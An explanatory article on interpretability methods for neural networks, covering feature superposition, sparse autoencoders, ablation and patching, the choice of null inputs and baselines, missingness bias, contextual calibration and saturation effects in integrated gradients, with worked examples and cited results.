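# Testing learned features in neural networks with null inputs and activation saturation

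## What a learned feature is and how an intervention tests it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes until the function performs a task such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody specifies in advance which properties of the input the network should rely on, but during training it comes to represent some of them internally. These properties are its learned features. For instance, some image models contain units that respond to curves. A researcher who thinks a network has learned a particular feature can test this by giving the network an empty input, removing the feature from the computation, or strengthening it until the output stops changing, and then comparing the result with an undisturbed run.

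### Activations and directions

A network computes in layers, and a typical unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, so each input corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

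Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have a running vector at each token (a word or piece of a word) that every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, traces to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the simplified form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives, one layer turns the stream r at position t into

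r(t) + Attn(r)ₜ + MLP(r(t)).

The attention term Attn brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, a small network, transforms only the vector at position t. Since each layer adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can add or subtract another vector partway through the network and run the later layers on the result.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) loosely defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The definition doesn't require the property to be human-understandable, because a network might use one that no human has noticed yet. For testing, the paper's geometric assumption matters more. It treats each feature i as a direction dᵢ in activation space, and the activation vector as the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature. A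 feature may be a very complicated function of the input, since only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, is assumed to be linear. In the best-known example, the word vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, yet networks can represent more features than that. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They trained small networks to squeeze five features through two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. With each feature absent 80% of the time it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The price is interference. Reading off feature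 i by projecting onto its (unit-length) direction returns the feature's own value plus a bit of every other active feature:

reading of i = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ) xⱼ.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so an experimenter who raises one feature by 1 also raises the reading of each neighbour by about 0.31. Overlapping directions can also make active features look absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features placed 120° apart in a plane. A ReLU readout recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone, but when all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, as it would be if none were present.

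In a real network the directions are unknown, and the usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For an input x with activation vector a(x), the encoder computes a value for each dictionary entry,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (a(x) − b) + cᵢ),

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a constant vector plus Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ. Here eᵢ, b and cᵢ are learned weights, and dᵢ is the learned decoder direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|, which pushes most of the values to zero on any given input. The result is a proposal rather than a discovery. If two features always occur together in the data, Zhao points out, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Shi and colleagues also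 cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### From presence to use

Suppose an SAE feature is active on pictures of dogs and on little else, or a probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's activations) can tell whether a sentence has a plural subject. Either finding shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Activations contain a lot of information that the network may not use, since anything correlated with the input leaves some trace in them.

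According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories set three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it must be possible for the network to misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only the first condition. The second is causal. On the interventionist account of causation, which Millière and Buckner adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Toward Transparent AI*. If a neuron in an image classifier robustly and uniquely detects dogs, disabling it should make the classifier worse at recognising dogs. They add that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others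 the experimenter disturbs at the same time, which seriously complicates such tests.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest level requires that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. The fifth level, causal use, requires that ablating or steering the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher has claimed. The sixth requires a full account that predicts the outcome of new interventions.

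### One dial, several settings

Most interventions on a feature change its value. In ablation, the experimenter replaces the value with a null value, a stand-in for absence such as zero or the feature's average, and runs the rest of the network. The choice of null value affects the result. Amplification raises the value to the largest it reaches on ordinary data, or beyond. Past that maximum, the activations are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything the network produces in normal operation. The experimenter can amplify a feature by clamping, which fixes it at a chosen value whatever the input, or by steering, which adds a multiple α of the feature's direction dᵢ to the activation a, giving a + αdᵢ. Inputs can be varied in a similar way. At the low end is a null input, which is meant to carry no information, such as a black image or the prompt "N/A".

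"Null" also has a sense unrelated to the null value that removes a real feature. A null feature is a placebo, a direction or unit that the researcher constructs to carry no meaning and tests in the same way as the real feature.

Amplification is also easy to confuse with saturation. The experimenter amplifies a feature, whereas saturation is a property of the response: the output hardly changes as the input or activation keeps growing. Saturation appears as a flat stretch on a response curve, which plots the measured output against the strength of the intervention. An experimenter can amplify a feature without reaching saturation, and a response can already be saturated at the feature's ordinary setting.

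### What to measure

A language model's final layer gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A researcher can measure the effect of an intervention by the change in a particular token's logit or probability, or in the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. Another measure is the change in loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, usually averaged over many tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), compares the whole distribution P from the run without the intervention with the distribution Q from the run with it, and is zero only when the two are identical. A researcher can also measure the distance between a later layer's activation vectors with and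 without the intervention.

These readouts can disagree about the same experiment. With two candidate answers, raising the right answer's lead by 2 logits takes its probability from 27% to 73% if the lead starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it starts at 4. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that once the right answer is the model's top guess, its log-probability stops rising meaningfully, even though the underlying confidence can still grow a good deal. A flat response curve may therefore result from saturation of the measuring scale, in which case it is little evidence about the feature.

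The choice of metric can make a large difference in practice. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) overwrote activations in GPT-2 XL with activations saved from another prompt to find where the model recalls facts. Their ratio for how strongly the effect stood out at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most because it ignores anything that raises both answers equally and behaves almost linearly in the residual stream. But if the model starts out confident in the wrong answer, any damage tends to flatten its output and so improve the logit difference. KL divergence registers any change in the output, helpful or harmful, but this includes changes unrelated to the question.

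### A function that defeats most of the tests

A function of two inputs shows how the dial can mislead even when the readout is beyond reproach. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje used it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) to show what goes wrong with common measures of importance:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

A network can compute min(1, x₁ + x₂) with a single ReLU unit, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs equal 1, their sum is 2 and the output is at its maximum of 1.

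| Test at (1, 1) | Inputs after the change | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Remove either input | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 |
| Remove both | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Double both | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient (effect of a tiny change) | about (1, 1) | 1, slope 0 |

Both inputs matter, since the output would be 0 without them. Yet removing either one alone, doubling them, and taking the gradient all show no effect, while removing both does. The first three tests miss the effect because the output is already at its ceiling at this operating point. At (0.3, 0.3), the output is 0.6, removing either input halves it, doubling both raises it to the ceiling, and the gradient with respect to each input is 1.

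The interventionist definition of cause still works in this example because it requires only that *some* intervention would change the output. Here, x₁ completely controls the output when x₂ is held at 0 but has no effect when x₂ is held at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues instead explain the whole difference in output between (1, 1) and a reference input, here (0, 0). Their basic rule for nonlinear units then credits each input with half of that difference. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the way from the reference to the actual input, also assigns credit to the inputs despite the zero gradient at (1, 1).

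### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a feature tests necessity: if the effect disappears, the feature was necessary for it. Inserting a feature where it was missing tests sufficiency: if the effect appears, the feature was enough to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how to do both with a pair of prompts. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, and checking whether "Rome" breaks down, is a test of necessity. Copying in the other direction, and checking whether "Rome" comes back, is a test of sufficiency. Zhao expresses the second result as a share of the gap between the two undisturbed runs,

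ρ = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where the clean run shows the behaviour, the corrupted run lacks it, and the patched run is the corrupted run with the copied activation in place. A ρ near 1 means that the copied activation restored nearly all of the behaviour.

Insertion and removal can give different results for the same input. Let (1, 1) be the clean case of the function above and (0, 0) the corrupted one. Inserting either input alone restores the output completely, so each has a ρ of 1, and the shares add up to 2. Removing either alone leaves the output unchanged, so the shares measured by necessity add up to 0. With inputs of 0 and 1, the function is an OR gate. An AND gate gives the reverse pattern, since each input is necessary and neither is sufficient. A researcher who runs only removals will therefore overlook the inputs to an OR gate, and one who runs only insertions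 will overlook the inputs to an AND gate.

Trained transformers contain approximate OR gates. When researchers disable certain attention heads (the units that move information between positions), backup heads that normally contribute little to the task partly replace them. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backups compensate for about 70% of the lost contribution, so disabling a head reveals only about 30% of what it was doing.

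Both conclusions hold only for the inputs that the researcher tried. Switching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that track the person, but it does not reveal a component that makes the answer a country, even if that component is necessary, because it does the same job in both prompts. Zhao also cautions that a feature that is necessary on one set of inputs may have a substitute on another, and that steering that produces a behaviour may have bypassed the upstream computation that normally activates the feature.

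## Null inputs: what a network does when it is shown nothing

A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so a network that receives a black photograph or a blank film review still spreads them over the available labels. That output is the null response. Some researchers study it directly to measure what the network tends to answer when the input favours no answer. Others use it as a baseline and measure how far the response to a real input departs from it. Both kinds of result are less reliable when the null input carries information, and nearly every candidate carries some.

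The usual null input for images is black. One argument for black is that its pixels are all zeros if the network receives raw brightness values. In a network of weighted sums, constants and ReLUs, an input of zeros makes the first layer's weights irrelevant. The first layer outputs ReLU(b₁) and the second outputs ReLU(W₂ ReLU(b₁) + b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the layers' constants and W₂ holds the second layer's weights. The null response therefore originates in the constants, and a network without any would give every label the same probability. Many image models, however, first subtract the average colour of the training photographs, which makes a flat grey image the zero input and turns black into a set of negative numbers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) add in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that black is an arbitrary choice for any model with constants, and for any image that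 the experimenter blanks only in part.

| Null input | What it removes | What information remains |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Shapes, textures, differences in colour | Darkness, which real objects can also have |
| Flat grey or average-colour image | The same | A typical brightness and colour, with none of a photograph's variation |
| Heavily blurred copy | Edges and fine texture | Rough layout and overall colour |
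| Random noise | The original content | Sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which can resemble texture |
| Pixel-by-pixel average of many photographs | Individual objects | Whatever the photographs have in common, such as a brighter top half |
| Empty string in a prompt | The text to be classified | The instructions, the examples and a visible gap |
| "N/A" in a prompt | The text to be classified | The instructions and examples, plus the ordinary meaning of "N/A" |
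| Random words or letters | The meaning of the sentence | Single words or letter patterns |
| Beginning-of-sequence token alone | The entire prompt | The fact that a text is starting |

### Choosing a null image

The formula for integrated gradients shows most plainly what can go wrong with black. The credit that the method gives to pixel i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i between x′ and x),

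where x is the real image and x′ the null image. If a pixel has the same value in both, the first factor is zero, and the pixel gets no credit however strongly the network depends on it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed the effect on a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts received no credit under a black baseline. They also give a medical example. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient arrives with a blood sugar of zero. With zero as the null value, the method reports that blood sugar had no part in the alarm, although a level of zero would be fatal. Removal tests have the same blind spot, since painting the black part of a whale black changes nothing.

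A reference image of any single colour gives no credit to pixels of that colour, so Sturmfels and colleagues considered alternatives. Moving each pixel as far as possible from its real value avoids this problem, but the result contains so much information about the original that it can hardly represent its absence. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change under blurring. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Another option is to use many real training images as references and average the credit over them, so that no single colour represents absence.

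To compare these options, they computed importance maps for 1,000 images that the Inception V4 classifier had labelled correctly, removed the top-ranked pixels, and recorded how fast the correct label's logit fell. They did not name a best baseline, though uniform noise and training images did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline's score depends partly on whether it represents missing pixels the same way the test does. When they instead cut out a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random map.

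A proof supports that suspicion about matching definitions, at least for linear models. Suppose the output is Σ wᵢxᵢ plus a constant. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best order in which to remove pixels depends on both weight and value. Adding noise drawn evenly from 0 to 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, so the best order depends only on the weights. A pixel with weight 1 and value 0.1 ranks below a pixel with weight 0.2 and value 1 under the first rule, but above it under the second. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that different explanation methods are optimal under the two rules. They found the same instability in practice when they ranked more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs.

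Noise can also add features as well as remove them. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) borrows a criterion from the mathematics of image smoothing, which requires that no local peak of brightness become brighter and no local trough darker as the disturbance grows. Edges and textures correspond to such peaks and troughs, so a disturbance that meets the criterion can only destroy them. Gaussian blur meets it, but fading an image to black can deepen existing troughs, and mixing in noise creates new peaks and troughs. In one of the paper's examples, a noise baseline led to an explanation of the label "starfish" that highlighted areas away from the animal. With blur, it is hard to choose the right amount. Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs with a filter 21 pixels wide and could still roughly make out what most of them showed. Much heavier blurring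 brings the picture close to a flat colour, which has the same problem as using a flat colour from the start.

The most direct check on a null image is to run the whole image through the network, and Picard and colleagues did this too. A neutral image should give nearly equal logits for all classes, but for most of the null images they tried, the network confidently predicted particular classes. They then measured how far each blanking method lowered the logits and how unusual the resulting activations were, judged by the distance to the nearest ordinary example. No method did well on both measures. The methods that removed the most information also pushed the images furthest off-distribution, and even an inpainting model, which fills a gap with plausible scenery, showed this trade-off.

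Picard and colleagues propose constructing a null image for each network. An optimiser adjusts the pixels until every activation in the layer before the output is zero. The logits are a weighted sum of those activations plus the last layer's biases, so for a null image they equal the biases. Picard and colleagues report that this gives a better compromise between removing information and staying close to ordinary images. The drawbacks are that the definition of "nothing" now depends on the network, and that an image can meet it without looking empty to a person.

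### Blank patches as evidence

Experimenters blank part of an image more often than all of it, for instance to find out whether a classifier needs a dog's snout to recognise the dog. But the blanking can itself distort the prediction, as Jain and colleagues showed in 2022. They divided 10,000 photographs from ImageNet (the standard collection with 1,000 object classes) into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and blacked out more and more of the patches before passing each image to a ResNet-50. When a random half of the patches was missing, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, among them maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. A grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network had apparently classified the mask. Jain and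 colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, which suggests that the lost content was not the cause. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the old ones. Filling the patches with the average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same result, and blurring them reduced the bias without removing it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that a fixed fill value doesn't necessarily remove information, because the pattern of the gaps can itself determine the prediction. It recommends inpainting or blurring, though both have the weaknesses described above.

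The bias also makes explanations unreliable. LIME, a widely used method, blanks random sets of regions, records the label's logit each time, and fits a linear model to find out which regions matter. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones did. They then removed the top-ranked regions and counted how many predictions changed. The rate was roughly the same whether the explanation came from the network itself, a ResNet trained with a different random seed, another architecture, or a random ranking. A researcher who had tested only the network's own explanation would have seen the predictions change and concluded that the explanation was right.

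One remedy is to leave the patches out. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, and its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the experimenter can drop some. When tokens were dropped, the predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when one changed, it usually changed to a related class. LIME's own explanation now beat the alternatives. Part of the improvement came from the architecture, since blacking out pixels also did less harm to the transformer than to the ResNet. The location of the gap can still be recovered, because the remaining tokens keep their position codes. Another remedy is to train with half of the patches missing, which largely fixes the problem in the ResNet. But that produces a different network, and findings about it may not hold for the original.

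### Contextual calibration

Researchers have used language models' responses to null inputs to correct the models' predictions. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a prompt with one negative and one positive film review, each with its label, followed by a third review to label. When they replaced the third review with "N/A", the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased classifier would have given 50%.

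Their method, contextual calibration, divides the probability of each label by the probability that the same label received for the null input. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives

q(y) = [p(y | test) / p(y | null)] / Σₖ [p(k | test) / p(k | null)].

Suppose the null response is 0.7 to 0.3 and a real review gets 0.6 to 0.4:

| Label | Null response | Test response | Test ÷ null | After rescaling |
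|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.61 |

The label flips to Negative. The model still gave Positive a probability above 0.5 on this review, but a lower one than it gave with no review, so the review itself counts as evidence for Negative. With two labels, the procedure is equivalent to moving the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to the probability of Positive on the null input, here 0.7.

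Only some of the bias that a null input measures is built into the weights. Zhao and colleagues traced the bias to the model favouring labels that were common in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. In a 14-way topic task with equally frequent classes, the model predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The order of the examples could matter even more. Swapping the two reviews in one prompt lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. The experimenter therefore has to measure the null response again whenever the examples, their order or the format changes. The beginning-of-sequence token alone is a poor null input here because it removes not only the review but also the rest of the prompt, which is the source of much of the bias.

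Calibration worked well where the uncorrected model did badly. On the 14-way task without any examples, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7%. On film reviews with eight examples, the model already scored 95.6%, and calibration made no real difference (95.3%). On a news-topic task, calibration came close to the best correction of the same form that the researchers could find using labelled data.

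The choice of null input changed accuracy by several points. In a smaller test on film reviews, with one example in the prompt, calibrating with "N/A" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.2%. The empty string raised it to 72.9% and a string of random letters to 79.3%, but the word "the" raised it only to 69.1%. The ranking differed on the news task, where "abc" did worst (57.3%, against 48.5% without calibration) and the empty string was among the best (64.7%). Averaging the null responses to "N/A", the empty string and a mask token gave 79.0% on film reviews and 66.5% on news, and Zhao and colleagues used that average in their main experiments. Averaging is a sensible precaution when nobody knows in advance which null input is the most neutral.

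Calibration with a null input fails more thoroughly on some tasks that require the model to compare two texts, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when "N/A" replaces both texts, the model leans towards "entailment", the label for a pair in which one text follows from the other. This is probably because the two texts are now identical. Calibration then corrects for a bias that real pairs do not produce, and can make the predictions worse. Using random words instead of "N/A" also failed on this kind of task.

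### Neurons that respond to absence

So far the worry has been that a null input contains something by accident. There is a deeper difficulty, which is that a network can respond to the fact that something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this precisely. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation. It takes very little to build one. Let

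z = ReLU(s − w · h),

where h is the activation of a unit that detects the concept, w is a positive number, and s is some source of excitation. The neuron is active when the concept is missing and falls silent when h is large enough.

Such a neuron's response to an empty image depends on s. If s is a constant, a black image leaves the neuron fully active because nothing suppresses it. If s comes from another feature, a black image removes the excitation along with the suppression. This happens in one of the toy networks in *What is Missing?*, which classifies small images by whether they contain a green pixel. Red and blue pixels excite its "no green" output, and green pixels suppress it. The network has no constants, so a completely black image gives zero on both outputs, even though the image contains no green. The null image that Picard and colleagues construct has the opposite problem,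 because the optimiser has to put the suppressing concept into the supposedly empty image to silence a neuron with a constant source of excitation.

Standard explanation methods tend to miss these neurons because the methods assign credit to pixels in the image, and a concept whose absence is evidence for "Irish setter" is normally not in a picture of an Irish setter. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the credit for a class on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. Patterns that suppress the class, such as another breed's snout, then receive negative credit. They also search for the image patches that activate a neuron least, measuring the activation before the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

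To test whether these patches suppress a neuron, they took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier. (A channel is a unit that the network applies at every position of the image.) They pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the activation again. They also pasted random patches to control for the damage that any pasted square does.

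| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, an older image classifier, a random patch lowered the average activation by 10% and a least-activating patch lowered it by 68%. In the ResNet-50, the figures were 11% and 83%. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 needed a different readout, the minimum over its tokens, so its numbers aren't directly comparable, but the least-activating patch again had a larger effect than the random one. The difference between the two patch types was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in the ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer.

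These counts are not very surprising, because the definition requires only that *some* pattern lower the activation, and in a network with many negative weights it would be odd if most channels lacked one. The patterns themselves are more interesting, because they sometimes make sense. One channel that was important for recognising Border collies responded least to patches of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, which would help to tell similar classes apart. But Hesse and colleagues picked three patches out of eight by hand for these illustrations, and the full sets were more mixed.

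They also tested whether suppression changes the network's predictions. For each photograph that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least-activating patches along the photograph's border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, against 8% with random patches. Suppression may not explain most of that gap, since a patch showing a different animal is also positive evidence for that animal. When they allowed the patches to lower activations but not raise them, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, against 3.5% with random patches. Suppression alone therefore affects predictions, but it accounts for only a small part of the original effect.

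The most practical example comes from a collection of skin photographs in which harmless lesions often appear next to a coloured sticker. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this flaw by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. The usual fix penalises the patch's effect on the "benign" output. A network trained this way reached 77% accuracy on images without patches, but it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions shown with a patch, because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. Penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" output as well raised the two figures to 81% and 43%. The accuracy on images without patches then equalled that of a network trained on unbiased images, but the patch still hid more than half of the cancers.

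Without any fix, the network classified every benign lesion correctly when the coloured patch was present, but only 4% of them when it was absent. A researcher who ran a removal test, blanking the patch to see how the network classifies the lesion alone, would find that it now predicts cancer and could easily conclude that something in the lesion looks malignant.

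## Scaling an input from nothing to full strength

A null input and a real one give only the two ends of a response curve. To measure the points in between, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, multiplied every pixel value of a photograph by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original photograph). They did this with thirty randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and Inception, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier. For each photograph, they took the class with the highest probability at α = 1 and plotted its probability against α.

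All thirty curves flattened, most of them by about α = 0.2. The softmax's upper limit of 1 cannot be the only cause, because the curves also flattened for photographs whose final probability was well below 1, and so did the curves for the logits, which have no upper limit. The researchers also measured the distance between the activation vectors of the dimmed and full images at each of several earlier layers, and these distances levelled off too. In the deepest of these layers, which has 50,176 activations, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) was below 0.01 once α passed 0.6.

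The flat logits are more informative than the angle. In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs without constants, multiplying the input by α multiplies every activation by α, so the angle would be zero at any brightness and the logits would rise in a straight line. Since the logits do flatten, something in the network, such as its constants, must offset the growing input. The constant inside the ReLU does this in the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) from the first section.

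How early the response flattens depends on the network. In a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, the curves were flat only from about α = 0.9. The researchers also tested an LSTM, an older type of language model, on twenty passages by scaling the vectors that represent the ten preceding words. In all but one passage, the probability of the next word started near zero, fluctuated at middle values of α and levelled off as α approached 1.

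### Why an important pixel can have a tiny gradient

Many researchers measured a pixel's importance by the gradient of the class score, but this can be misleading. Inception labelled one of the photographs "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network did not need them to recognise the camera.

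The odds in favour of "reflex camera" rose from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1, a bigger change than the probabilities suggest. The blanked areas had apparently counted a little against the label. The importance map used absolute gradients, so it would highlight pixels that counted against the label as well as those that favoured it. Even so, the map was a poor guide to what made the network recognise a camera.

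The cause is the same as for the zero gradient of min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), where the output has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a single-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In the 2016 paper, they suggest that this happens to features during training, with the gradients of important features starting large and shrinking once the network has learned the features well enough for the input to be far from the decision boundary. If they are right, a tiny gradient is sometimes a sign that the network has learned a feature well.

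### Adding up the gradients

When the researchers computed gradients for dimmed copies of the camera photograph, the most important pixels at low α were on the camera, and the gradients there were also far larger than at full brightness. Integrated gradients, the method whose blind spot for black pixels came up in the previous section, uses the gradients from the whole path between the baseline x′ and the real input x. Written as an integral, with F as the output, the credit for input i is

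IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The slope of the response curve at any α is

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ,

so summing the credits is the same as integrating this slope, which gives the total rise of the curve:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

This property, called completeness, also provides a check on the calculation. If the sum is far off, the computer took too few steps.

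As the input to min(1, x₁ + x₂) is scaled from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), it passes through the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each input is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so its credit is 0.5, and the two credits add up to the output's total change of 1. Scaling both inputs further into the flat region doesn't change the credits. At (2, 2), the output reaches its ceiling at α = 0.25, so the average gradient is 0.25 and each credit is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

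In a real example, the LSTM assigned "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The plain gradient for "more" was slightly negative (−0.0009), whereas integrated gradients attributed 0.66 to "more" and a combined −0.13 to the three other words. The improvement was more modest for photographs. In 82 of 100 images, integrated gradients placed more of the importance inside a hand-drawn box around the object than the plain gradient did, with an average difference of 8.4 percentage points.

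The equal split in the toy example depends on raising both inputs together. Raising x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ would give x₁ all the credit, and the reverse order would give it all to x₂. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path with a theorem that no other path always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

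A credit of zero does not show that an input is unnecessary, either. The 2017 paper considers min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Since x₁ is smaller all along the path, it gets all the credit and x₂ gets none. Yet setting x₂ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Raising the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each a credit of 0.5. The paper describes the choice between the two answers as somewhat subjective.

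### The flat stretch dominates the result

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that gradients from the saturated part of the path contribute substantially to the integral, even though the output barely changes there. For 2,500 ImageNet photographs, they located the point α* at which the correct label's logit had completed 90% of its total change. They then computed the integral separately for the path before α* (unsaturated) and after it (saturated), a method they call Split IG.

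| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α* | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| Norm of saturated part ÷ norm of unsaturated part | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Faithfulness, unsaturated part | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness, full path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness, saturated part | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Sensitivity, unsaturated part | 0.534 | 0.771 | 0.597 |
| Sensitivity, full path | 0.571 | 0.807 | 0.712 |
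| Sensitivity, saturated part | 0.671 | 0.915 | 0.896 |

In Inception-v3, the last tenth of the logit's change took up 72% of the path on average, and the credits from that stretch had about 2.5 times the norm (overall size) of the credits from the rest. Completeness allows such large credits because it fixes only their sum. Credits of +5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, but both are large enough to dominate an importance map. Likewise, the curve is flat whenever the terms in the formula for dF/dα cancel, even if the individual gradients are sizeable. The gradients were largest where the logit rose, but they stayed well above zero on the flat stretch, which was also much longer. *IG2* (2024), a later method, also starts from the fact that the gradient and the path point in different directions on a flat stretch, so it treats the path there as moving along unimportant features.

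The choice of readout partly explains the contrast with the 2016 experiment, which used gradients of the probability and found that they nearly vanished at high α. As Miglani and colleagues point out, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the label's own logit by p(1 − p), where p is the label's probability. For the reflex camera, p is 0.9938, so that factor is about 0.006.

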